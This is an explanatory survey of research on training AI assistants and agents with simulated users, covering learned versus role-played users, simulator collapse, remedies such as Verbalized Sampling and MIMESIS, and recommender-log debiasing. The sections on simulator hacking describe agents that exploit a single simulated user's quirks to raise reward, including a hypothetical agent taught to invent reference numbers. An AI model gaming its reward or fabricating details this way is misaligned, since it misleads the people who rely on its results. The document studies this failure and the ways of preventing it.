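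Asking for clarification is a form of deference, and Wu and colleagues tested whether the habit carried over to questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. The trained assistant asked more often, but had only partly learned when to ask. Before training, the assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions and 10% of the clear ones. After training, those rates rose to 53% and about 28%.

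### Human tests of assistants trained with role-played users

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked for at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the untrained assistant, the untrained assistant with a prompt telling it to ask questions, or the trained assistant. People who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied on average and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the untrained one. About 57% of them rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39%.

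The assistant that only had a prompt also asked questions, but people took longest with it, and one complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". Practice with a role-played user therefore seems to have taught the trained assistant something that the prompt did not, although one person said that the trained assistant also asked for information they had already given. The untrained assistant had the opposite fault, and one participant wrote that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

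This is good evidence that training with a role-played user can produce an assistant people like better. It doesn't show whether a more realistic user would have worked better, since Wu and colleagues trained with only one kind of role-played user.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used role-played users in a wider range of conversations, including travel bookings, τ-bench tasks and guessing games. A training run could need about 4 million messages from the simulated user, so they simulated the user with a free model, Qwen3-32B, in training and with the more expensive GPT-4o in testing. They then replaced GPT-4o with people in two games.

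In one game, the agent asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of. The smaller of two trained agents guessed correctly in 25 of 41 rounds with GPT-4o and 32 of 41 with people. The larger agent guessed correctly in 23 rounds with GPT-4o and 32 with people. In the other game, the agent reconstructs the hidden story behind a strange event. The smaller agent scored 0.18 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with people.

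The agents did better with people because people gave more help. GPT-4o mostly answered yes, no or maybe, while people offered hints such as "The event kind of happens in the past, but not that far". Simulated users can therefore also be less cooperative than real ones, the opposite of the problem on τ-bench. The agents handled these hints well, though their training partners had rarely offered them. But the human players were only five computer science students, and Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary. They also didn't have people play with an untrained agent, so we can't tell from the test how much the training helped.

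### Four simulated users, one training method

Suh and colleagues judged each simulated user by how well the assistant trained with it served people. This avoids relying on fidelity scores, which Zhou and colleagues later showed can miss serious faults. To isolate the effect of the simulated user, Suh's team started every assistant from the same Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and used the same judges, scoring instructions and training algorithm.

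They built four simulated users from one larger Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters:

- The plain role-played user writes every message itself, including the first, following a prompt taken from Wu and colleagues' work.
- The second user has the same prompt, but each conversation opens with a message that a real person wrote.
- The third also opens with a real message, but its prompt may give it a persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The personas are based on the difficult customers that Shim and colleagues designed.
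- The learned user opens with a real message too, but further training on 268,636 WildChat conversations has taught it to predict what the person wrote next, or whether they stopped.

The method for the learned user largely follows *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM. UserLM was trained on 343,951 WildChat conversations, which supplied about a million examples of what a user did next. It played customers unrealistically on τ-bench. Suh and colleagues expect their own learned user to have trouble there too, because people chat differently when they have a specific task and because the model never learned to follow long task instructions. A simulated user trained on WildChat may therefore be realistic in open-ended chat but not elsewhere.

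Each conversation has an intent, a short description of what the user wants. A language model writes the intent by summarizing a real WildChat conversation. The simulated user sees the intent, but the assistant has to work it out from the messages, much as the Minecraft assistant had to infer the target house.

For each intent, the assistant has five conversations with the simulated user, each up to five turns long. Two language models compare each conversation with the intent and score the assistant from 0 to 10 for how useful, clear and relevant it was. The average of the two scores is the reward. When the simulated user has a persona, it keeps the same one in all five conversations, so the assistant doesn't lose points just for meeting a more difficult user. A full training run takes about 100,000 conversations.

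### What 283 people preferred

Participants in Suh and colleagues' human study did the same three kinds of writing as those in the *CollabLLM* study, but each compared two assistants side by side, and the conversation continued from whichever reply they picked. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
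|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Learned user against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Learned user against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant trained with the plain role-played user was no more popular than the untrained one. People preferred the assistant trained with the learned user to either of these, but they still chose the other reply about two times in five.

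People described the replies of the assistant trained with the learned user as more personal and more closely tied to the conversation, though some found them too long or too literary. People liked the thorough, polished drafts from the assistant trained with plain role-play, but often found them stiff and full of bullet points. The untrained assistant did well when people wanted something short.

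The learned user wrote realistic follow-up messages, and its conversations also began with real requests, while the plain role-played user made up its own. Either difference could explain why people preferred the assistant trained with the learned user. Suh and colleagues didn't test the other two assistants with people, but they compared all four on a benchmark.

### Separating the first message from the rest

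WildBench consists of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations that were held back from the public collection. The assistant writes only the last reply, and language models check it against about 11 requirements written for that conversation. Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench than for the training reward, so an assistant couldn't score well just by having learned what the training judges rated highly.

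| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned user | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real first messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between plain role-play and the learned user. If people's preferences follow the same pattern, much of the learned user's advantage in the human study came from starting with real requests. But the assistant trained with the learned user also beat the one trained with personas in 58.5% of WildBench conversations, and both had real first messages, so the realistic follow-ups seem to matter too.

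The benchmark may favor the learned user somewhat, because both come from WildChat. Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once at each size, so part of any difference could be luck. They got the same ranking when they started from an even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The results don't settle whether the accuracy or the variety of simulated users matters more. The learned user imitates many thousands of people, so it is probably both more accurate and more varied than a user role-played from a single prompt. Personas add variety without using more human data, but they had little effect. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error. However, there were only a few personas, and a large population of different role-played users might have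 done better.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to recorded WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three trained with role-played users and tied with the one trained with the learned user. But WildBench suits single-reply training unusually well, because it also scores single replies to real conversations. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the learned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 than the one trained on single replies.

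### Testing every assistant with every simulated user

The cross-simulator test included a second learned user that no assistant had trained with. It was learned from a later WildChat collection in which people mostly talked to newer OpenAI models. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real first message | Trained with personas | Trained with learned user |
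|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the learned user scored highest with every simulated user, including the role-played ones it had not trained with. It beat the assistant trained with the plain role-played user by nearly 10 points when both were tested with the learned user, but the two scored almost the same with the plain role-played user. A developer who tested only with that user would hardly have noticed the difference.

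The test correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer, but it was much less accurate about how much training had helped. The assistant trained with plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one even when tested with the learned user, yet people liked the two equally. This is possibly because the test used the same judges as training, so all the trained assistants had learned to produce what those judges rewarded.

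Suh and colleagues also found that, in conversations starting from a real first message, the gap between the assistant trained with the learned user and the one trained with role-play grew over time when the learned user was the test partner. Both assistants scored lower in later turns, but the role-play-trained assistant's scores fell faster. When the role-played user was the test partner, the gap hardly changed. This fits the idea that small mismatches accumulate over a conversation. In the human study, people also tended to prefer the assistant trained with the learned user more strongly in later turns, though there were too few choices at each turn to be sure.

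### A larger model helped only the learned user

Suh and colleagues repeated the persona training with two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to test whether the role-played users did badly because the model behind them was weak. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original assistant, and neither difference was significant. A more capable model may write more fluently but no more like a real user.

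Larger learned users did produce better assistants. Assistants trained with 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter user models met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because larger models learn the range of human messages more accurately, but the evidence for that explanation is mixed. The user models' predictions of real users' messages improved most between 7 and 14 billion parameters, yet the assistants trained with those two models performed about equally well. The clear gain came with the 32-billion-parameter model, which predicted messages only slightly better than the 14-billion one.

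Other measures of fidelity also gave mixed results. The learned user was closer than the role-played users to real people in its spelling mistakes, punctuation and message length. It also usually stopped when the real person had stopped, while the role-played users almost never ended a conversation. Ranking the simulated users by length, meaning or when they stopped gave roughly the same order as ranking the assistants trained with them, but ranking them by average word length or capitalization did not. Wrong capitalization in a simulated user probably does little harm to an assistant's training, but a user who never ends the conversation gives the assistant no practice at recognizing when a person wants to stop.

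In a newer study, Phan and colleagues used a far stronger model for the role-playing. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with MIMESIS, their much smaller learned user, in the kinds of conversation that Qian and colleagues had assembled. They then tested both agents with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points to the other agent's 26.1, so a powerful role-player doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

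But MIMESIS differs from the earlier learned user in ways that might matter. It learned partly from people's accounts of why they sent each message, and it had extra training in 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify. Its advantage could come from being more difficult as well as more human. Phan and colleagues also compared the trained agents only in conversations with simulated users.

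### What the assistants got better at

In creative writing, the assistant trained with the learned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the WildBench requirements than the one trained with plain role-play. The gain was 11.8 points in role-playing tasks and 10.2 in editing. The difference in mathematics and coding was not significant.

A finer breakdown of the results fits this pattern. Training with the learned user made the assistant's replies clearer, more specific, more neutral and more culturally sensitive than the untrained assistant's. It made no significant difference to whether calculations were right, code worked, or replies kept to a required length and format. Practice conversations can teach an assistant to work out what kind of story someone wants, but they apparently did little to improve its math.

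Both the benchmark and the human study measured how good the replies looked to a judge or a reader. For a story or a blog post, that is close to actual helpfulness, since the writer usually knows best whether a draft suits them. It would be a weaker guide for medical or legal questions, where people may like a wrong answer. The human study included only writing tasks, partly to avoid collecting personal information and partly because anyone can do them.

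These results also provide little evidence about deference. Suh and colleagues did not report how often each assistant asked a question, accepted a correction or left a decision to the user. WildBench ends after one reply, so it cannot reward an assistant for asking a question that would improve a later reply. The human study could in principle reward such a question, but the assistant that asked it was competing with another that might already have produced a complete draft.

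The assistants' small size is another limit, because a model with 3 billion parameters may have had more to learn from realistic follow-ups than a leading model would. The learned user could also become less reliable during training, because it was trained on conversations with older OpenAI models. As the assistant changes, it may lead conversations into situations where the learned user's replies are no longer realistic. An assistant can learn to exploit such errors, which is a risk with any single simulated user.

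### Why the two human studies may differ

Suh and colleagues used the same kinds of writing task and nearly the same role-play prompt as Wu and colleagues, but people saw no benefit from the role-played user. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The most important difference may be the reward. Wu and colleagues rewarded drafts that came close to a specific article, penalized long conversations, and gave credit for interaction. Suh and colleagues used only the judges' ratings of helpfulness. Their judges knew the user's intent, but a one-line intent gives much less information about what the user would accept than a complete article does. A role-played user with an article in mind could also object to particular details, which would give the assistant a reason to ask about them.

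The assistants also differed. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with its own untrained version, which participants found too agreeable. Suh and colleagues started with a smaller model from another family. If that model already did reasonably well on these writing tasks, training with a role-played user had less room to improve it.

The two studies also collected people's judgments differently. In the *CollabLLM* study, each person used one assistant throughout and rated the whole experience, so a few early questions could improve the final document before it was rated. In Suh and colleagues' study, people chose between two replies at every turn, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation for both assistants. Neither assistant could follow its own approach throughout, which may have hidden some of the benefits of planning ahead.

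Nobody has yet compared an assistant trained with a learned user to one trained with a role-played user, using *CollabLLM*'s reward for both. So we can't yet tell how much of *CollabLLM*'s success depended on its simulated user and how much on its forward-looking reward tied to a definite goal.

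## Agents that exploit a single simulated user, and the remedies tried

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, training with the plain role-played user raised an assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked the assistant no better than the untrained one. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) describe "simulator collapse", a failure that could produce this result. A language model playing the user tends to react in much the same way every time, so the agent learns whatever works best on that reaction. Its reward keeps rising while its results with other users stall or fall.

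### How a narrow simulated user misleads training

The underlying fault is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs vary less than those of the people it simulates. Suppose 60% of a writing assistant's users are happy with an immediate draft, while the other 40% want the assistant to ask what they have in mind. A collapsed simulator plays the first kind of user 95% of the time. The table shows how often two policies would satisfy the user.

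| Policy | Users who want a draft | Users who want to be asked | Real users (60:40) | Collapsed simulator (95:5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft at once | 90% | 20% | 62.0% | 86.5% |
| Ask first | 75% | 80% | 77.0% | 75.3% |

An assistant trained with the collapsed simulator stops asking questions. Its success rate rises from about 75% to 86.5% in simulation but falls from 77% to 62% with people.

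Drafting at once is the better policy only if more than 80% of users want it. The simulator could therefore get the 60:40 split badly wrong and still train the agent not to draft at once, as long as at least 20% of the simulated users were the less common type.

An even better assistant would work out from the first message which kind of user it had. This would add 24 points to the success of an assistant that always drafts at once with real users, but only 3 with the collapsed simulator. The collapsed simulator would also give the assistant little practice at telling users apart. With eight practice conversations per task, about two-thirds of tasks would include no user who wants to be asked, compared with fewer than 2% under the real mix of users.

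*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* attributes much of the problem to the training that turns a language model into an assistant. This 2026 paper cites evidence that such models keep the same assistant-like language even when a prompt gives them a persona. It recommends building simulated users from base models, which have not had this training and keep more variety. Variety alone doesn't make a base model realistic, though, since the untuned models that Phan and colleagues tried as τ-bench customers were harder to serve than real people.

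*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that the narrowness is not inherent in language models, and that enough further training on data from the right people should bring a model's variety close to theirs. It measures the remaining gap as the chance that two of the model's outputs match, minus the chance that two of the people's do. In the example, two simulated users want the same thing 90.5% of the time and two real users 52% of the time, so the gap is 38.5 points. A gap of zero would mean that the model is as varied as the people, and a negative gap would mean that it is more varied.

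### Simulator hacking in customer-service agents

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that as an agent trained with one simulated user, its results with other users got worse. They trained their agents on generated customer-service tasks and tested them on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telecom tasks.

The experiment varied the simulated customer's temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model departs from its most likely next word. At temperature T, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, a 60:40 choice between two words stays 60:40. At 0.1, it becomes about 98:2, so the model produces nearly the same text every time.

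Zeng and colleagues trained two agents with simulated customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2, one at a temperature of 0.1 and the other at 1.0. The agent with the more predictable, low-temperature customer learned faster and earned more reward in training. Its test scores stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the test customer. When GPT-4.1 played the test customer instead, the agent's score on the shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

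A developer who watched only the training reward would have picked the wrong agent and trained it for too long. Testing with a second simulator during training would have revealed both mistakes.

The reward depended on the final database, as on τ-bench, so the agent could not raise it simply by pleasing the customer. An objective check on the outcome is therefore not enough to prevent this failure. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or more favorable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. They call this user-simulator hacking, but their evidence is the pattern of scores, not examples of the phrasings. The experiment used GPT-4.1 in place of real customers, so it shows that the agent's skill did not transfer to another model but does not show how the agent would have done with people.

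Raising the temperature is easy but limited, because it only spreads probability among replies that are already likely under the model. Turning the collapsed simulator's 95:5 split back into 60:40 would require a temperature of about 7, at which a language model produces gibberish. Zeng and colleagues call their fix an initial step and suggest using several models as customers, varying the personas, and adding customers who interrupt.

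A larger simulator is not a reliable alternative. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a small agent on shop tasks in which either the 20-billion- or the 120-billion-parameter version of the same model played the customer. The table gives success rates on 34 test tasks.

| Customer in training | Passes through the training tasks | Tested with the 20-billion model | Tested with the 120-billion model |
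|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| 20-billion model | 4 | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| 120-billion model | 4 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| 20-billion model | 8 | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| 120-billion model | 8 | 46.1% | 44.1% |

After four training passes, each agent did better than the other with the simulated customer it had trained with. The agent trained with the smaller model did slightly worse with the larger model than an untrained agent did. This pattern disappeared after eight passes. The researchers trained each agent only once, and scores varied by several points between rounds of testing, so they don't treat any of these differences as stable. They then used a single simulator and varied how much of the customer's information reached the agent.

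### Widening the range of replies

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies that make the simulated users more varied. One of them, Verbalized Sampling, has the model write out several possible replies with a probability for each, and the program then draws one. In the writing example, the model might give a 70% chance that the user accepts the draft and a 30% chance that the user complains that the assistant never asked what they wanted. A model that nearly always accepts the draft when simulating the user may still be able to describe the complaint.

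The stated probabilities are the model's guesses about people and may be wrong. But in the example, a guess of 70% would be good enough to teach the assistant to ask first.

The other remedy, Co-Training, replaces the single fixed simulator with a population of simulators that train alongside the agent. The agent is less likely to settle on a trick that works on one simulator, because the trick may fail on the others and the simulators keep changing.

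Unlike the frozen partners in Fictitious Co-Play, these simulators can adapt to the agent, which brings back a problem from self-play. Suh and colleagues warn that populations trained together can converge on conventions that people don't understand. Much depends on how the simulators are rewarded. If they are rewarded whenever the agent succeeds, they may learn to be easy to serve.

Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on τ²-bench, on the cooperation benchmark CooperBench, and on Persuasion for Good, in which one participant tries to persuade another to give to charity. With simulators not used in training, Verbalized Sampling improved success by up to 9% over training with a single simulator, and Co-Training by up to 14%. Training with a single simulator also narrowed the agents' range of strategies, while both remedies preserved it.

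The gain was similar in the human study. This is important evidence that variety can substitute for accuracy, since neither remedy needs recordings of people. It also suggests that private conventions did not cancel out the benefit. However, 9% and 14% are the largest gains, so gains on a typical task are likely to be smaller.

### Making a single simulator more human

Other researchers have kept the single fixed simulator and tried to make it behave more like a person. The most elaborate attempt is MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues built from Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters and trained in three stages.

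1. The model learns from conversations between people and assistants to predict the person's next message, as other learned users do.
2. It learns to write a private thought before each message. The examples come from ThoughtTrace, a collection in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's last reply. Ordinary recordings leave this out, so a model trained only on them can pick up people's wording without their reasons.
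3. It practices a wide range of simulation tasks by reinforcement learning. One task covers 13 behavior patterns that the researchers found in ThoughtTrace, such as judging the assistant by criteria the user never mentions, gradually changing the requirements, and refusing to clarify.

For the 13 patterns, the model plays a customer talking to a fixed support agent. It earns reward for showing the assigned behavior at a suitable moment, sounding natural and keeping to the facts of the case. For example, a customer can only withhold a detail they have. The model loses reward if it describes the behavior instead of acting it out, which should discourage the exaggerated stage directions that role-played users tend to write.

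On the RealUserSim benchmark's fidelity index, the larger version scored 94.0 and Claude Opus 5, the next best, scored 80.6. The widest gaps were in how users give information and how they pace a conversation. The two models were much closer on a broader index of simulation skills, at 65.7 and 64.9. General models were still better at role-playing and at simulating social situations.

Phan and colleagues froze the larger version and compared it with GPT-5.5 as a training partner. They tested the two resulting agents on eight kinds of task, including three that neither had practiced. The last column of the table shows results for a third agent, which received coaching as well as practice with MIMESIS.

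| Simulated user in testing | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.6 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Osim-8B | 25.7 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 27.0 | 30.7 | 32.5 |
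| Sotopia-7B | 24.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| Average | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The agent trained with GPT-5.5 trailed the MIMESIS-trained agent by more than 4 points when tested with GPT-5.6, even though GPT-5.6 is a later model from the same company, which might have given the GPT-5.5 agent an advantage. The MIMESIS-trained agent led by an average of 3.4 points with the general models and by the same average with the last four test users, which are purpose-built simulators. Its lead is therefore not explained by any similarity to MIMESIS that these simulators may have.

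The same two agents produced all nine wins, so the wins don't count as nine independent experiments. Because the test included no real people, it also doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

MIMESIS is also a single frozen simulator, which Yu and colleagues advise against. Phan and colleagues report training curves covering 100 steps, while the agent in *LOGIGEN* began to get worse only after 600 or more. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, but the MIMESIS agent may not have trained long enough to find its partner's weaknesses.

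In the coaching, another model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message after a practice conversation, then writes a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. The training algorithm compares how likely the agent would be to write each word of its own reply with and without the note, and reinforces most strongly the words that the note makes more likely. The agent doesn't see any notes once it is in use. Coaching raised the score with every test user, but the simulator invents the thoughts, so the agent now depends on their accuracy as well as that of the messages.

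*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) relies on the simulator even more heavily. Its simulated user rates each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view, and the ratings serve as the training reward. Assistants trained this way did better than ones rewarded by a separate judge, and training took much less computation. But the same model supplies both the conversation and the score, so there is no outside judge to catch its mistakes.

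### Alignment with a stand-in for people

Wang and colleagues, who proved the H²δ bound, tested whether making a simulator more accurate improves the agent. Their agent, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, had to help a simulated user edit a document or solve a math problem. The user knew the target document or the correct answer. One version of the user was a Qwen2.5 model that was only prompted, and the "aligned" version was trained further on recorded conversations.

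The table gives the agents' results. The editing score, BLEU, measures how closely the wording of the final document matches the target.

| Training | Editing score | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulated user | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Aligned simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted user made the agent clearly worse at editing than it was before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the user, which often accepted bad work or gave away the answer too early.

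Training with the aligned user fixed this, but the resulting agent was not clearly better at editing than the one trained without a simulated user. In math, it scored 2.2 points higher than the agent trained with the prompted user, but this difference was also within the variation between test runs.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, a much larger model prompted to act as a user, to generate the recordings for alignment, so none came from people. The same model then played the user in the tests and judged the math answers. The aligned user therefore imitated the test user, which gave its agent a large advantage. The experiment supports the general point that an agent does better when its training partner resembles the partner it will meet later, but it doesn't show that the aligned user resembled a person.

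### When the agent changes and the simulator does not

Even a simulator built from real conversations can go wrong when developers use it with a new agent, because it learned how people reacted to the original agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen.

The problem arises when developers label each recorded conversation after it has ended and train the simulator to act out the label. Suppose the users labeled "frustrated" were frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful. The simulator learns to write angry messages whenever it is given that label, and it will keep writing them even to a new agent that answers perfectly.

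In one numerical example, a shop's agent can recommend either of two items. Customers buy the better one 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half the recorded conversations are labelled "bought". A simulator trained on these labels will play a buyer half the time, whichever item the agent recommends. A new agent that always recommends the better item would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones.

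The example concerns testing, but the simulator would be just as bad for training. The label settles the outcome before the agent says anything, so an agent practicing with this simulator gets the same reward for either item and has no reason to learn which is better.

Developers might try to correct for the change of agent by giving more weight to simulated conversations that would be more common in reality. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that these weights can become wildly uneven. If every turn adds at least a certain amount of variation, η, the variance of the weights after T turns is at least

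(1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.1, this value is about 1.6 after 10 turns and 5.7 after 20, so a few conversations come to dominate the result even if the simulator reproduces the labeled data perfectly.

The researchers suggest three ways to avoid the problem. Developers can use only labels that describe the user before the conversation, such as a lack of patience. They can have the simulator update the user's mood at each turn, using only what has happened so far. Or they can give the simulator information about the new agent's policy. A simulated user with little patience would then become frustrated with a bad agent and stay calm with a good one. In tests on two collections of conversations, simulators built in these ways kept more natural variety and worked better with unfamiliar agents.

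A simulator that learns from recordings can avoid this failure. In the clothes-shopping study, simulated shoppers trained only on conversations with a good recommender still became frustrated with a bad one.

Training also pushes an agent toward behavior that exploits the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulated customer is realistic in 99% of conversations but accepts any answer that includes a reference number, even an invented one. If the agent rarely invents numbers before training, the simulator will look accurate, but training with it may teach the agent to invent one every time.

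Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore argue that developers should judge a simulator by the agent it misjudges most. In the notation of the H²δ bound, they look for the simulator that makes the following as small as possible:

the maximum, over all policies π, of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|

Their method searches for policies that expose the simulator's errors, collects real data on what happens under those policies, and retrains the simulator. They prove that the search can be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent is rewarded for reaching situations the simulator predicts badly.

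In simulated control tasks, the method cut prediction errors in the situations that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained in the simulator came close to the best possible performance. Dann and colleagues didn't test it on simulated users, where every round would require real people to talk to agents chosen for behaving in ways the simulator can't predict. That would be slow and sometimes unpleasant.

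### What the remedies require and who tested them

The table compares the main remedies, including the learned user from the 283-person study.

| Remedy | What it needs | What the researchers tested it with |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature (Zeng and colleagues) | A changed setting | Another language model as the customer |
| Verbalized Sampling or Co-Training (Yu and colleagues) | A new way of sampling replies, or several simulators that train with the agent | Unfamiliar simulators and real people |
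| Learned user (Suh and colleagues) | Hundreds of thousands of real conversations | Other simulated users and real people |
| MIMESIS (Phan and colleagues) | Real conversations, users' reported thoughts and reinforcement learning | Nine unfamiliar simulators |
| Aligned simulator (Wang and colleagues) | Conversations with people or a stand-in | The language model that the simulator imitated |
| Labels that don't depend on the old agent (Tennenholtz and colleagues) | Facts about users from before the conversation, or labels for each turn | Two collections of conversations |
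| Searching for the simulator's worst errors (Dann and colleagues) | New real-world data in every round | Control tasks without users |

Of the remedies with some human evidence behind them, Verbalized Sampling is probably the easiest to try, because it needs neither recordings nor a newly trained simulator. The learned user is harder to build, but it is the only realistic simulator here for which people have directly compared the resulting assistant with one trained by role-play. Suh and colleagues did not include an assistant trained with a population of simulators, and Yu and colleagues measured their gains against training with a single simulator. The two human studies therefore do not show whether an agent trained with varied simulators would serve people better than one trained with a more accurate simulator.

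## Recommender systems trained on simulated choices

Tennenholtz and colleagues' two-item shop example showed how a simulated user can learn the wrong reactions from records made with an old agent. Recommender systems, which choose the products, songs or videos a person sees, are especially prone to this problem because developers usually build their simulated users from logs of what people clicked, rated or bought while an earlier recommender was in use.

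### Why recommenders practice on simulated users

Many recommenders only predict what a person will click next. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning is trained to maximize clicks or sales over a whole visit or longer, so it has to try out recommendations and learn from the results. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, point out that many researchers have no customers to test recommendations on, and that researchers with customers risk showing them many things they dislike.

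A log contains people's responses only to the items they saw. A new recommender will often pick other items, and a simulated user supplies the missing responses. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues, 2022) describes simulators as a compromise between testing on logs and experimenting on live users.

These ways of testing can give conflicting results. A simple test on logs checks whether a recommender picks the items that people later chose. If someone would have loved a film but never came across it, the test counts recommending it as a mistake. Tian and Ekstrand (2020) found in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* that missing data can make a recommender based on popularity look better than a perfect personalized one. Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) add in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing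 Recommender Systems* that simple log-based scores often correlate poorly with live results.

A recommender can try anything on simulated users, but the test results are only as accurate as the simulation. Companies therefore also run A/B tests, live experiments in which some customers get the new recommender and others get the old one.

### How logs mislead, and how to correct them

People mostly rate items they chose, and they tend to choose items they expect to like. They also come across popular items more often, partly because recommenders promote them. Logged ratings are therefore not a fair sample of the ratings people would give to all items, a problem known as selection bias.

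The effect can be large. In a collection of Yahoo song ratings, 24.6% of the ratings people gave in ordinary use were 5 out of 5. When 5,400 users rated songs picked at random, only 2.6% of their ratings were 5 out of 5.

Suppose a catalog has 1,000 items, half of which deserve a rating of 5 and half a rating of 1. People rate each good item with probability 0.5 and each bad item with probability 0.1.

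| | Items that deserve 5 | Items that deserve 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ratings in the log | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Weight of each rating | 1/0.5 = 2 | 1/0.1 = 10 | – |
| Total weight | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The average rating in the log is (250 × 5 + 50 × 1)/300 = 4.33, but the true average is 3, so a simulated user built from the raw log would rate items far too highly. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its probability of being in the log corrects this. Each rating of a bad item then stands for ten items, and each rating of a good item stands for two. The weighted average is (500 × 5 + 500 × 1)/1,000 = 3. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, because statisticians call the probability of a rating its propensity.

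The correction depends on knowing the probabilities, which developers usually have to estimate. If they estimated the 0.1 as 0.2, each low rating would get half the weight it should, and the average would be 3.67. If people never rated bad items, no weighting could make up for the missing ratings.

Even with the right probabilities, the corrected average can vary a lot by chance when a few ratings carry large weights. With 100 items instead of 1,000, we would expect five low ratings but could easily get three or seven. If the number of high ratings were exactly as expected, the corrected average would be 3.5 with three low ratings and 2.67 with seven.

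Factors that the log doesn't record, such as an advertising campaign, may also affect both which items people rate and how much they like them. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) attributes the weak results of several correction methods in its tests to erratic weights, probabilities that are hard to estimate, and hidden factors like these.

### SOFA: correcting the log before building the user

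Huang's team built this correction into a simulator called SOFA, which has two components. One is a table of each user's predicted rating for each item. SOFA describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. It fits these numbers to the logged ratings, weighting each rating by the inverse of its estimated probability of being logged.

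The other component makes the simulated user click on an item if its predicted rating is above 3 and skip it otherwise. The recommender shows one item at a time for ten turns, gaining 1 point per click and losing 2 per skip.

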